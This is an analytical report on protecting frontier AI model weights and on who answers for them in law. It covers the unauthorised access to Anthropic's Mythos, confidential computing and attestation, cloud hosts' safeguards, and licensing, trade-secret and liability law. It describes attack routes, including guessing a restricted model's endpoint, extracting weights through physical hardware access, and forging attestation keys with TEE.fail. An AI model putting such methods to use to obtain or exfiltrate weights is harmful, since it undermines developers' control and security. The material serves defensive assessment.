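The most prominent case of 2026 involved unauthorized access to a model, not theft of its weights. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including AWS, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations, so that they could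 fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity work.

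The group got in with the help of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and it guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, added that the guess drew on information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. The leak at Mercor had made it easier to misuse access at the contractor, and the formula that treats leaks as independent leaves out this kind of link between firms.

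Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. Because the group did not have the weights, it could not remove the model's trained-in safeguards or pass the model on, and Anthropic or the contractor could shut it out. But a developer can cut off improper access only after noticing it, and the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after getting in.

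David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and each added company made a breach more likely. The formula supports this reasoning if it counts people instead of firms. For example, if 2,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving away their access in a year, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model. That is possible, but a hobby group getting in by guessing an address is little evidence of what a foreign government has done.

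#### What the cases can support

There appears to be no public report of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights from a cloud host, but this is only mildly reassuring.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that cloud firms have guarded other developers' frontier weights for a combined 20 host-years, where one host-year is one firm guarding them for one year. If each host had a 14 percent risk of theft per year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of no theft over those 20 host-years. An absence of known thefts therefore cannot rule out a yearly risk as high as 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a risk above 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 host-years without a theft.

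That calculation also assumes that every theft becomes public. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because somebody posted the files, and the Mythos case because somebody talked to a journalist. An intelligence agency that stole weights would do neither. The victim might never find out, and if it did, it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet unless a law or contract required it to disclose the theft. The known cases are therefore mostly the work of enthusiasts who wanted to share or show off what they had, and are weak evidence of how often professional spies succeed.

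The cases show that vetted customers and contractors can let a model or access to it leak, sometimes within days. They are too few to estimate a yearly leak rate for any kind of holder, or to tell whether cloud firms guard weights better than developers do. For now, a developer choosing a host has to judge it by testing its defences, because a host with no publicly known leaks could just as easily have been lucky or not disclosed them.

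## Tests of whether a host can be kept from reading the weights it runs

A host can store a developer's encrypted weights without the key, but the weights must be decrypted to run. The chips multiply the user's input by the actual weights to produce an answer, so the weights have to be readable somewhere on a machine the host owns. *Security Model*, the AI developer Cohere's documentation for a protected service, warns that without special hardware the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory".

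Cryptographers can compute on data without decrypting it, but their methods are far too slow for a large model. The best known, homomorphic encryption, can make a calculation take 10,000 times as long. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) notes that recognising handwritten digits, a beginner's exercise in machine learning, takes minutes this way. The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which hardware decrypts the weights but hides them from the machine's operator.

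### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing relies on a sealed part of a computer called an enclave, or trusted execution environment. The processor keeps every other program out of the enclave's memory, including the operating system, and turns off the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run. A developer also needs to tell a real enclave from a fake one at a distance, so the processor produces signed evidence of what it is running. The whole process has five steps:

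1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in the host's storage. The decryption key stays in a separate key service.
2. The host starts an enclave with a program that loads and runs models.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of that program, which changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a secret key of its own.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the developer approved.
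5. If both are correct, the key service sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can open. The enclave then decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

Steps 3 and 4 are called remote attestation. Suppose an engineer at the host adds a line to the program that saves the decrypted weights to a disk. The program's fingerprint no longer matches, so the key service does not send the key, and the engineer has only an encrypted file. Chrapek and colleagues also use attestation to detect whether a cloud firm has secretly swapped in a cheaper, compressed version of a model, since the developer can check the model's fingerprint too.

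The developer still has to trust several parties. The chip maker must keep its signing keys secret, because anyone with them could vouch for a fake enclave. Whoever writes and compiles the enclave program could hide a function in it that leaks the weights. Whoever controls the key service could give the key away. If the hardware cannot resist someone who opens the server, the developer must also trust whoever guards the building.

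Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publishes a design of this kind for customers who want to run a proprietary model on their own machines. The company promises that the developer keeps "exclusive control of model weights" even though the encrypted file and the servers are on the customer's premises. If Nvidia's promise holds, a developer could install its model there without giving the customer a usable copy. But the customer would have unlimited time alone with the hardware to try to extract the weights.

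### The design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out what a developer would need from a host. The two firms assume an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's machines, networks and storage. They also assume the developer, host and customer do not trust one another, so their design is meant to protect against the host as well as outside hackers.

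Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the cloud firm to guarantee that its hardware isolates the enclave, that nobody can forge an attestation, and that decryption happens only inside the enclave. They also describe optional limits on the cloud firm's staff. Barring staff from signing in to a machine is not always enough, because they may have administrative tools that can duplicate the machine or change its security settings. In June 2025, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the products of AWS, Google and Microsoft made "some of the guarantees".

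A developer can follow most of this design and still depend on the host's good behaviour, depending on where it puts the key service.

| Where the key service runs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the developer's account on the host's cloud | It works with the host's enclaves with little extra engineering | The host could bypass the rules and use the key |
| On the developer's own machines | The host cannot change the rules | The developer must build and defend the service and its connection to the host |
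| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | It is hard to build, because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

Storing the decryption keys in a key service in the host's own cloud is the most convenient option, but it protects the weights least against the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the host "essentially has access" to such a service. Anyone allowed to edit the service's rules could also authorise themselves to decrypt the weights. It is not publicly known where the keys for the hosted copies of Claude or GPT are kept.

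If the developer runs the key service, it also regains some operational control. It can stop the host from starting more copies by refusing to release the key to new enclaves, though copies already running would continue. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights.

If the host or the developer compiles the enclave program alone, the other cannot be sure that the finished program matches the source code they agreed on. To avoid this, both can compile the same code and check that the results are identical. If someone later finds a flaw in the program, the developer must revoke the old version's access to the key, or an attacker could run that version to get at the weights.

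The design covers only inference, so it does not protect an unencrypted backup that the developer leaves somewhere else. It also leaves out the connections between AI chips, although a large model usually runs on several chips at once. *OpenPcc* (2026), which covers a rival system for private inference, calls the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper a "high-level overview" with no working implementation. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper is good evidence that Anthropic knew what protection from a host would require, but not that any host provides it.

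### Amazon's Nitro system and Mantle

AWS builds its servers around Nitro, a system of its own chips and software launched in 2017. Separate hardware handles storage, networking and administration, and nobody can log in to the software that divides a server among customers. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of commands, all of which AWS logs. AWS states that nobody can read the memory of a customer's machine, not even operators with "the highest privileges". Amazon applies the same principle to AI, writing that the infrastructure operator "must have no ability to access" model weights.

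AWS has offered attestation for isolated enclaves since 2020. In September 2025, it extended attestation to whole rented machines (AWS, 2025), so a customer can set its key service to withhold keys from any machine running unapproved software. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a conference talk, adds that this includes machines with AI chips.

These promises protect whoever rents the machine. When Anthropic rents servers from AWS, Anthropic is the customer, and Claude's weights are part of the customer data that AWS says it cannot read. But on Bedrock, AWS runs the models in its own account. Keeping Nitro's operators out of a customer's machine does not by itself restrict the AWS team that writes Bedrock's software.

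Mantle, Bedrock's newer serving system, partly fills this gap. AWS bars staff from signing in and also uses attestation for the services that handle model weights. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a 2026 post, AWS security chief Amy Herzog claims "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" for Mantle. Claude is available through Mantle, according to Anthropic's setup instructions.

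AWS's explicit no-access claim for Mantle covers only customers' data. AWS mentions attestation for weights but doesn't explain who checks it. If the developer checks it and holds the key, AWS cannot run altered software on the weights unnoticed. If AWS does both, Mantle protects the weights from a rogue AWS employee, but AWS's management could approve a version of the software that copies them.

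#### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity firm, to review Nitro. Redford and Kuan (2023) assessed seven AWS claims in *AWS Nitro System API e Rivendicazioni di Sicurezza*, the Italian edition of NCC Group's report. AWS claimed that its employees cannot sign in to the servers or read customers' content, encrypted storage or encrypted network traffic. It also claimed that every administrative command needs authorisation and leaves a record, and that the servers run only tested and signed software.

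Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's design fully supported all seven claims. They judged that a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure, so the main danger would be interrupted service for a customer, not data theft.

They reached these conclusions by interviewing Nitro's engineers, including the chief engineer, and reading AWS's internal documents. They neither tried to break in nor closely examined how AWS had built the components, and they wrote that they could not confirm the finished system matched its design. Their review also left out Nitro's specialised cards, its firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware), its hypervisor (the software that divides up a server) and the physical security of the data centres, and it did not mention AI chips.

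AWS has not always made clear that NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System's design rather than a working system. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, quoted NCC Group's finding with its qualifier, "As a matter of design". Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, told a conference that the review had "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". A developer that read only Wilson's account could easily think that NCC Group had tested the servers.

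Redford and Kuan also relied partly on incentives, noting that AWS's employees have no business reason to read customers' data. This argument is convincing for a bank's records but less so for a frontier model's weights, which Amazon could use to improve its own models.

AWS has since strengthened one of the parts that NCC Group left out. In 2026 it launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates the virtual machines on a server. According to Wilson, 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof show, among other things, that information cannot pass between those machines without authorisation. This is much stronger evidence than interviews, because the proof covers how the software behaves, not just what its designers intended. But a proof about software assumes the hardware works as specified, so it does not cover tampering with the server. It also cannot stop AWS from installing different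 software.

### Protection on the AI chips

During inference, the weights are mostly in the memory of the AI chips, so protecting only the main processor is not enough. Nvidia's H100 was the first AI chip of its type to support confidential computing, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a post from Stanford University's Hazy Research laboratory. The post describes all code and data on the chip as encrypted, but Pattern Labs, Anthropic, and Jain and colleagues all say the weights are unencrypted in the chip's own memory.

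The second account is more convincing because Jain and colleagues explain that decrypting the weights at every step of an answer would slow the chip down too much. Access rules therefore stop unauthorised software from reading the chip's memory, but they may not stop someone who can probe the hardware directly.

A host can also connect an AI chip without such features to a protected processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight" because the weights travel from the processor to the chip unencrypted.

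Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's own Trainium chips for Claude. In 2024 AWS planned to keep data encrypted all the way to Trainium2 and to machines with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. AWS now says that Nitro's protections cover machines with Trainium chips, and Wilson made the same claim for AI accelerators in general. Neither explained how a Trainium chip protects the weights in its memory. Attestation would not show whether someone with physical access could read the chip, because it only shows which software a machine is running.

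#### What Google and Microsoft offer

Microsoft's confidential virtual machines use AMD processors. Microsoft's *Confidential Computing* (2024) describes a design in which an AMD security processor attests to the software layer Microsoft adds, so Microsoft would need AMD's signing key, or a flaw in AMD's hardware, to fake the attestation. AWS both designs Nitro's security hardware and runs the cloud, so Nitro's attestation is less useful to a developer that distrusts AWS. AWS notes that it also rents out machines with AMD's protection, but a developer would have to choose them.

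Google Cloud software lets a customer's application check, before sending a prompt, that it is talking to an approved program in protected memory. Google runs some of its own AI features on a protected service called Private AI Compute, and NCC Group began reviewing selected parts of that service in spring 2025. *OpenPcc* argues that outsiders can hardly verify the service's security, because Google has not published the service's source code or supplied the finished program for inspection.

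Both of these Google products are mainly meant to protect users' data. The same hardware could protect another developer's weights, but a cloud firm offering it is not evidence that Claude or GPT runs on it. Jain and colleagues write that most inference runs without confidential computing because it adds about 10 to 20 percent to response times.

Chrapek and colleagues measured a smaller performance loss, less than 10 percent, when they ran two Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights inside Intel enclaves. But these models were tiny by frontier standards and ran on one machine's main processors. A frontier model has to pass data between many AI chips, so the higher estimate is probably the better guide. Even a 5 percent loss of capacity on the machines that Anthropic rents from SpaceX would waste about $62 million a month.

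### Attacks with access to the hardware

Researchers have extracted models in several ways from servers without confidential computing, which encrypts the connection between the processor and the AI chip. Jain and colleagues cite one attack in which someone with physical access to that connection recovered an exact copy of a model. In another, an attacker who controlled a neighbouring machine's low-level software copied an AI chip's memory without interrupting the service.

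In October 2025 two academic teams published attacks on servers that did use confidential computing. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham defeated memory protection on Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost about $50. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, succeeded against newer processors and cost less than $1,000. Both attacks required physical access to the server and control of its system software.

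TEE.fail is more worrying for model weights because the researchers recovered keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave, so a developer's key service might send it the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers also showed that false evidence could make work on Nvidia's AI chips appear protected when it was not.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop this kind of physical attack. That limit is reasonable if the cloud firm is honest and the attacker is outside the building, but it is a serious gap if the cloud firm is the attacker. The firm owns the servers, already controls their system software, and can easily afford the remaining cost of less than $1,000.

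#### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues propose a different defence in *CloakLM*. Models normally sit in memory in large, regular blocks, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM scatters and shuffles the weights, and only the authorised software has the information needed to put them back in order. It also makes the weights harder to capture on their way to the AI chip.

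CloakLM needs no special hardware. In tests with LLaMA and Qwen models, Jain and colleagues measured "near-native" performance, so it slows models much less than confidential computing does. They recommend using the two together.

CloakLM's stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". It makes a stolen memory dump harder to use, but it does not defend against someone who takes over the server's operating system, hypervisor or firmware. It could stop a technician with a probe, but not a cloud firm willing to change the system beneath the developer's software.

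### RAND's security levels

The 2024 RAND study by Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights, according to the attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their routine operations |
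| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

A system at each level should also stop attackers at lower levels. Nevo and colleagues recommended the top two levels for models whose theft would be especially dangerous.

For SL4 and SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic strongly recommended confidential computing where it was available, with three conditions. The enclave must resist physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be created in the enclave and stay there. Independent checks must confirm that the enclave's code uses the weights only for the AI work and does not leak them. SL5 should also include a team of experts who search for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights.

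Current cloud products do not meet the first condition if they rely on processors not designed to resist physical attacks. A key service in the host's cloud does not meet the second. Current methods can meet the third, because the developer and the host can inspect the same source code and compile it independently.

In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered a stricter arrangement for SL4 and SL5 models, in which even the developer's employees could not read the weights directly from the start of training. This would take away many people's ability to steal the weights, but the developer would have to train and finish the model inside enclaves, which the two companies' inference design does not cover.

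### Curious employees and determined management

The weights are best protected against a single employee of the host who wants to look at them or sell them. On a well-designed system, this person cannot sign in to the server, read its memory or install altered software without colleagues' approval, and the attempt would leave a record. Redford and Kuan judged that even a malicious Nitro developer could not slip unauthorised functions into the system. The public evidence is still mostly about designs, and a test in which outsiders tried to take weights from a working server would be more convincing.

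A technician who can handle the servers is harder to stop. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* states that the company strictly controls physical access to its data centres. Guards, cameras and rules against working alone could make tampering risky, particularly if an attack takes several visits. A foreign intelligence service might still recruit a technician or place one of its own people in the job, and it could wait years for the one success it needs.

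The host's senior management can bypass more of the defences because it decides who may enter the data centre, which software the company signs and, if the keys are in the host's cloud, who can use them. A theft on management's orders is unlikely, partly because it would need help from engineers who might report it, but the hardware alone would not prevent it. The dispute over Anthropic's security commitment is partly about this threat.

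A developer could make such a theft harder by keeping the keys on its own machines and compiling the enclave program independently. Those measures would not be enough to stop someone who can use access to the hardware to forge an attestation. To prevent that, the developer would need tamper-resistant servers or its own inspectors in the host's data centre.

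## Whom a licence binds and who answers for harm in law

Because hardware cannot reliably stop a host's management from copying the weights, a developer also has to rely on the law. Its legal position is strongest against the firm that signed the licence and weakens as a copy passes to people who never signed it. Other rules determine which firm must prevent misuse of a model and which must pay the victims. Most of the new safety duties fall on the firm that trained the model, even if another firm has since changed it.

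### Contract, trade secrecy and copyright

A developer and licensee can agree to almost any licence terms, including how the licensee guards the weights, whether the developer may inspect the licensee's data centres and what the licensee owes if the weights leak. If the licensee breaks the contract, a court can award damages or order it to stop. But the contract binds only the parties to it, so someone else who gets the weights from the licensee has no obligations under it. The developer may still have a claim against anyone who knowingly persuaded the licensee to break the contract.

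Trade secret law can also reach people who signed nothing. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act in the United States, the owner of a secret can sue them if they knew, or had reason to know, that it came from theft or a breach of confidence. The European Union (EU) has a similar rule for people who "ought" to have known. Weight values can qualify as trade secrets. In the United States, the law firm Mayer Brown explains, the owner must take reasonable steps to protect the information. The information must also be valuable because others do not generally know it and cannot easily work it out by proper means.

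Sharing a trade secret does not end its legal protection if each recipient has to keep it confidential. But WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, guidance from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that secrecy works particularly well when outsiders see only an AI system's output. A developer that licenses copies of its model weights gives up some of that advantage. If it gave dozens of customers copies on loose terms, it might struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret.

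Copyright would be the most useful right against people not bound by a licence, because an owner can sue even someone who copied a work innocently. But it may not cover weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, considers weights unlikely to qualify in the United States because training generates them and no human writes them. Patents are unlikely to cover bare numbers either, and the United States has no separate right in databases. In Europe, the French law firm Dreyfus (2026) finds that a trained model fits neither copyright nor the EU's database right.

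A developer could reply that people choose the training data, the network's design and the training method, and that copying a compiled program infringes copyright even though nobody typed its ones and zeros. The comparison with compiled programs is weak, because a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas no one decides what each weight should be. Copyright also excludes purely functional material, and weights are numbers that make a machine work. No court appears to have settled whether copyright protects weights.

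In *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, McCabe (2026) argues that companies have responded by using contracts to claim what copyright does not give them, and calls the results "contractual derivatives". For example, a licence might state that the developer owns every model the licensee fine-tunes from its weights. That term binds the licensee but not a third party who obtains the fine-tuned model.

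### What happens to a leaked copy

Suppose a developer licenses its weights to a cloud firm. An engineer at the cloud firm takes a copy and sells it to a start-up whose founder knows where it came from. The start-up then sells it to a manufacturer, claiming to have trained the model itself. Someone at the manufacturer posts the files online, where copies spread widely, and a stranger downloads one.

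| Who has the copy | Contract claim by the developer | Trade secret claim | Copyright claim, if weights qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud firm | Yes, if it broke its security terms | Yes, if it misused or disclosed the weights | Yes, for copying outside the licence |
| The engineer | Usually none, since the engineer's contract is with the cloud firm | Yes | Yes |
| The start-up | None, except perhaps for inducing a breach | Yes, because the founder knew | Yes |
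| The manufacturer | None | Only once it has reason to know the truth | Yes, even before then |
| The stranger | None | Probably none | Yes |

If the manufacturer keeps using the weights after it receives a letter from the developer, it does so with reason to know that they are stolen. But a US court can sometimes let such a buyer continue in return for a reasonable royalty, if the buyer had committed itself heavily before it learned of the theft. A manufacturer that had rebuilt its factories around the model would have a better case than one that had installed it a week before the letter arrived.

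Publication is the most damaging step because information that everyone can download is no longer secret, although a brief exposure might not end the secret. In 2004 a California appeals court refused to stop a man from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because so many websites already had it that the secret had probably been lost. The same reasoning would help the stranger in the example. The developer could still sue the engineer, and perhaps the cloud firm, for the value of the lost secret, but winning damages would not get the copies back.

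Publication of the weights could also weaken confidentiality duties in the developer's other licences. Confidentiality clauses commonly exclude information that becomes public through no fault of the recipient, so another licensee might no longer have to keep the weights secret, though it would still have to obey separate limits on how it uses them.

After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites that carried unofficial copies, but gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the requests. No court ruled on whether Meta had a copyright to enforce. Takedown requests can still slow the spread of a model, because a website may remove a file to avoid trouble even if the copyright claim is doubtful.

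### When a licence or a developer comes to an end

Once a licence ends, the licensee may no longer use the weights. If it keeps running the model, the developer can sue for breach of contract and under trade secret law. A well-drafted licence also requires a senior employee of the licensee to certify that the company has deleted its copies, and may let the developer inspect the company's systems.

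If the licensee keeps a fine-tuned version of the model, a trade secret claim is plausible even if the contract does not mention fine-tuned versions, because the version still contains much of the secret. For a distilled model, the developer would need a clause covering models trained on its model's outputs, or would have to persuade a court that distillation misused its secrets. Lawyers have not settled whether distillation counts as misuse, and an article from the legal publisher Mondaq lists it among the new threats to AI trade secrets.

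#### If the developer goes bankrupt

In a US bankruptcy, a court-appointed trustee or the company itself can "reject" contracts that are still running. In 1985 a federal appeals court held that a licensee lost its right to use a technology when the bankrupt licensor rejected the licence. Firms that depended on licensed software could therefore suddenly lose it if the licensor went bankrupt. Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

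Under section 365(n), a licensee whose licence is rejected in bankruptcy can either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep the rights it had just before the bankruptcy for the rest of the licence's term. If it keeps them, it must go on paying royalties and cannot deduct its losses from them. It can also demand a copy of the technology if the contract entitled it to one. The statutory definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so the section can protect a licensee of weights even if copyright doesn't cover the weights.

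The licensee cannot make the bankrupt developer keep its other promises, such as supplying repairs. A model could therefore keep running for years after the firm that understood it best had stopped working on it. A licensee with broad rights, like Microsoft, could fix faults itself. A cloud firm allowed only to serve the model might have to choose between running a version with a known weakness and switching it off. Customers who buy access through an interface would be worse off commercially, because they have bought a service and probably have no licence for section 365(n) to preserve.

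The trustee might also sell the developer's own copy of the weights to pay the developer's creditors. The trustee's main duty is to raise money, so the highest bidder could win unless a regulator objected.

A licensee can go bankrupt too, and its trustee may want to sell the licence with the rest of the business. US courts generally do not allow this for non-exclusive patent and copyright licences unless the licensor consents. The rule for trade secret licences is less certain and depends more on state law and the contract. A developer that wants to choose who holds its weights should therefore prohibit transfer in every licence.

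### Which firm has safety duties

Laws on frontier AI assign duties by role and by computing power. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A licensee fine-tunes it with another 10²⁴ operations, weakening its safeguards, and sells the result under its own name in California, New York and the EU. A customer uses that version to write malicious software that shuts down several hospitals, and 12 patients die.

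| Law | Who has the main duties | When a firm that modifies the model takes them on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A firm that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Probably when its own training passes 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | Probably the same | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
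| EU AI Act | The firm that develops a model and puts it on the EU market | When its changes use more than a third of the original training computation | Model duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

#### California and New York

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" includes making the model available to another firm for use, modification or copying, so a private licence can trigger the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer.

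In the hospital example, the original developer has these duties and the licensee probably does not. Fine-tuning counts towards a model's total computation, but on the most natural reading, a firm becomes a frontier developer through the computation it uses itself. The licensee used 1 percent of the threshold. If it had also trained its own frontier model, it would already be a frontier developer and would probably have to publish a report on a substantially modified version of another developer's model.

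The developer might not have to report the deaths to the state. SB 53 treats misuse as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Fewer deaths can be reportable if they result from unauthorised modification of the weights, but the licence authorised this fine-tuning. If 60 patients had died, the developer would normally have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, though it could still have argued that the licensee's version was no longer one of its own models.

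Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, so the patients' families could not sue under it. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the Act will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended version follows SB 53 closely, with a shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It would probably treat the hospital example the same way.

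Under the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a firm that received all the rights in a model would take over the developer's duties, provided the developer kept none of those rights. A non-exclusive licence would never have met that condition, so OpenAI would have kept the duties despite Microsoft's very broad rights. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois has since passed a frontier safety bill too.

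#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the firm that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. These providers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

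Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model usually becomes the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. In the hospital example, that threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The licensee used 10²⁴, a hundredth of that, so it is not the provider of a new model. The developer remains the provider of the original.

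If the modifying firm does not know how much computation the original took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Oddly, a licensee that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations would become a provider if it didn't know the original figure, but not if it knew the figure was 3 × 10²⁶. A close partner with detailed information about the model could therefore have fewer duties than a firm without that information.

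A rule based on computation spares the many firms that adapt a model for narrow purposes, such as reading medical scans. But computation is a poor measure of changes in safety because removing safeguards takes very little of it. The Commission calls the one-third test indicative, so it could look at other evidence. More firms may soon adapt models without reaching that threshold. Microsoft has offered to let businesses adapt its MAI models, as Dobler (2026) reported in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, and few that accept are likely to use close to a third of the original computation.

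A cloud firm that only serves a model is not its developer under the state laws, nor normally its provider in the EU. The provider must protect the model's physical infrastructure, but that duty extends to buildings the cloud firm owns. The developer therefore has to secure that protection by contract, and a regulator that found it inadequate would normally pursue the developer, not the cloud firm.

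### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Victims usually rely on tort law, the general law on compensation for harm, which has no threshold for computing power. The best-known US ruling on a technology partner's liability for an AI model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the developer of the Character.AI app, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been talking with chatbots on the app for months.

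Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, described the complex history between Google and Character Technologies. According to Garcia's complaint, the founders of Character Technologies had built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it because of company safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 and started Character Technologies. Google began supplying it with cloud services and AI chips in May 2023, then licensed its model and rehired the founders in August 2024.

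Google asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed the app. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and on that basis the court let two theories proceed.

Under the theory of component liability, the maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable if it participates substantially in building the component into a product and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the product could not have existed without Google's chips. The court thought this could amount to substantial participation, although the app's use of technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough.

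The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge and substantial help. Google's own researchers had warned that users might read too much meaning into LaMDA's words, and the court held that such reports could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. Routine business services do not count as substantial help, but Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. The court contrasted Google's services with Twitter's, which the Supreme Court found in 2023 had been available to the terrorist group ISIS on the same terms as to everyone else.

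The court also treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. It dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created any component of the app.

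The claims against Google survived because of what it had allegedly supplied before Sewell's death. Its licence came about five months after the death and could not have contributed to it, so the ruling does not establish that taking a licence makes a firm liable for what the model did earlier. For today's deals, this makes providing specialised help riskier than merely owning shares or holding a licence. A cloud firm that adapts its chips and software to one developer's model, and places its engineers on that developer's team, resembles Google as described in Garcia's complaint more than a company that rents out standard servers does.

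Garcia's allegations never went to trial. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle her case and similar ones brought by several other families. They did not publish the terms. No appeal court reviewed the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The directive covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. A component can be intangible, so a model built into another firm's product probably counts as one.

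In the hospital example, the licensee sold the model under its own name, so it is a manufacturer. The developer could be liable as the maker of a component if the model was defective and made the licensee's product defective. Each would then be liable for all of the patients' losses, though one that paid more than its share could seek money from the other. The customer's crime would not reduce what the two firms owed if a defect had also contributed to the harm.

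The developer's best defence is that the licensee's changes caused the defect. A component maker is not liable for a defect that comes from the design of the larger product. However, a manufacturer can remain responsible for later changes within its "control", which includes changes it authorised another firm to make. A licence that permits fine-tuning might therefore leave the developer liable for defects the fine-tuning causes. Courts have yet to decide how these rules apply together to AI models.

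The families would first have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court might find that a model without the usual safeguards fails this test, or it might regard the attack as a crime committed with a working tool. If the technical evidence is too complex for the families to prove their case fully, a judge can presume a defect or its causal link to the harm. Judges can also order firms to disclose relevant evidence. Only individuals can claim, so the hospitals would have to use other laws to recover their own losses.

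### Indemnities between firms

An indemnity is one party's promise to cover another's legal costs and damages. The best-known indemnities in cloud AI terms concern copyright. Microsoft promises to defend business customers if someone claims that the output of its AI services infringes copyright, provided the customers used the required safeguards. That promise would not help a customer facing a claim over a death at a hospital. Such contracts also commonly require the customer to compensate the provider for claims arising from the customer's misuse.

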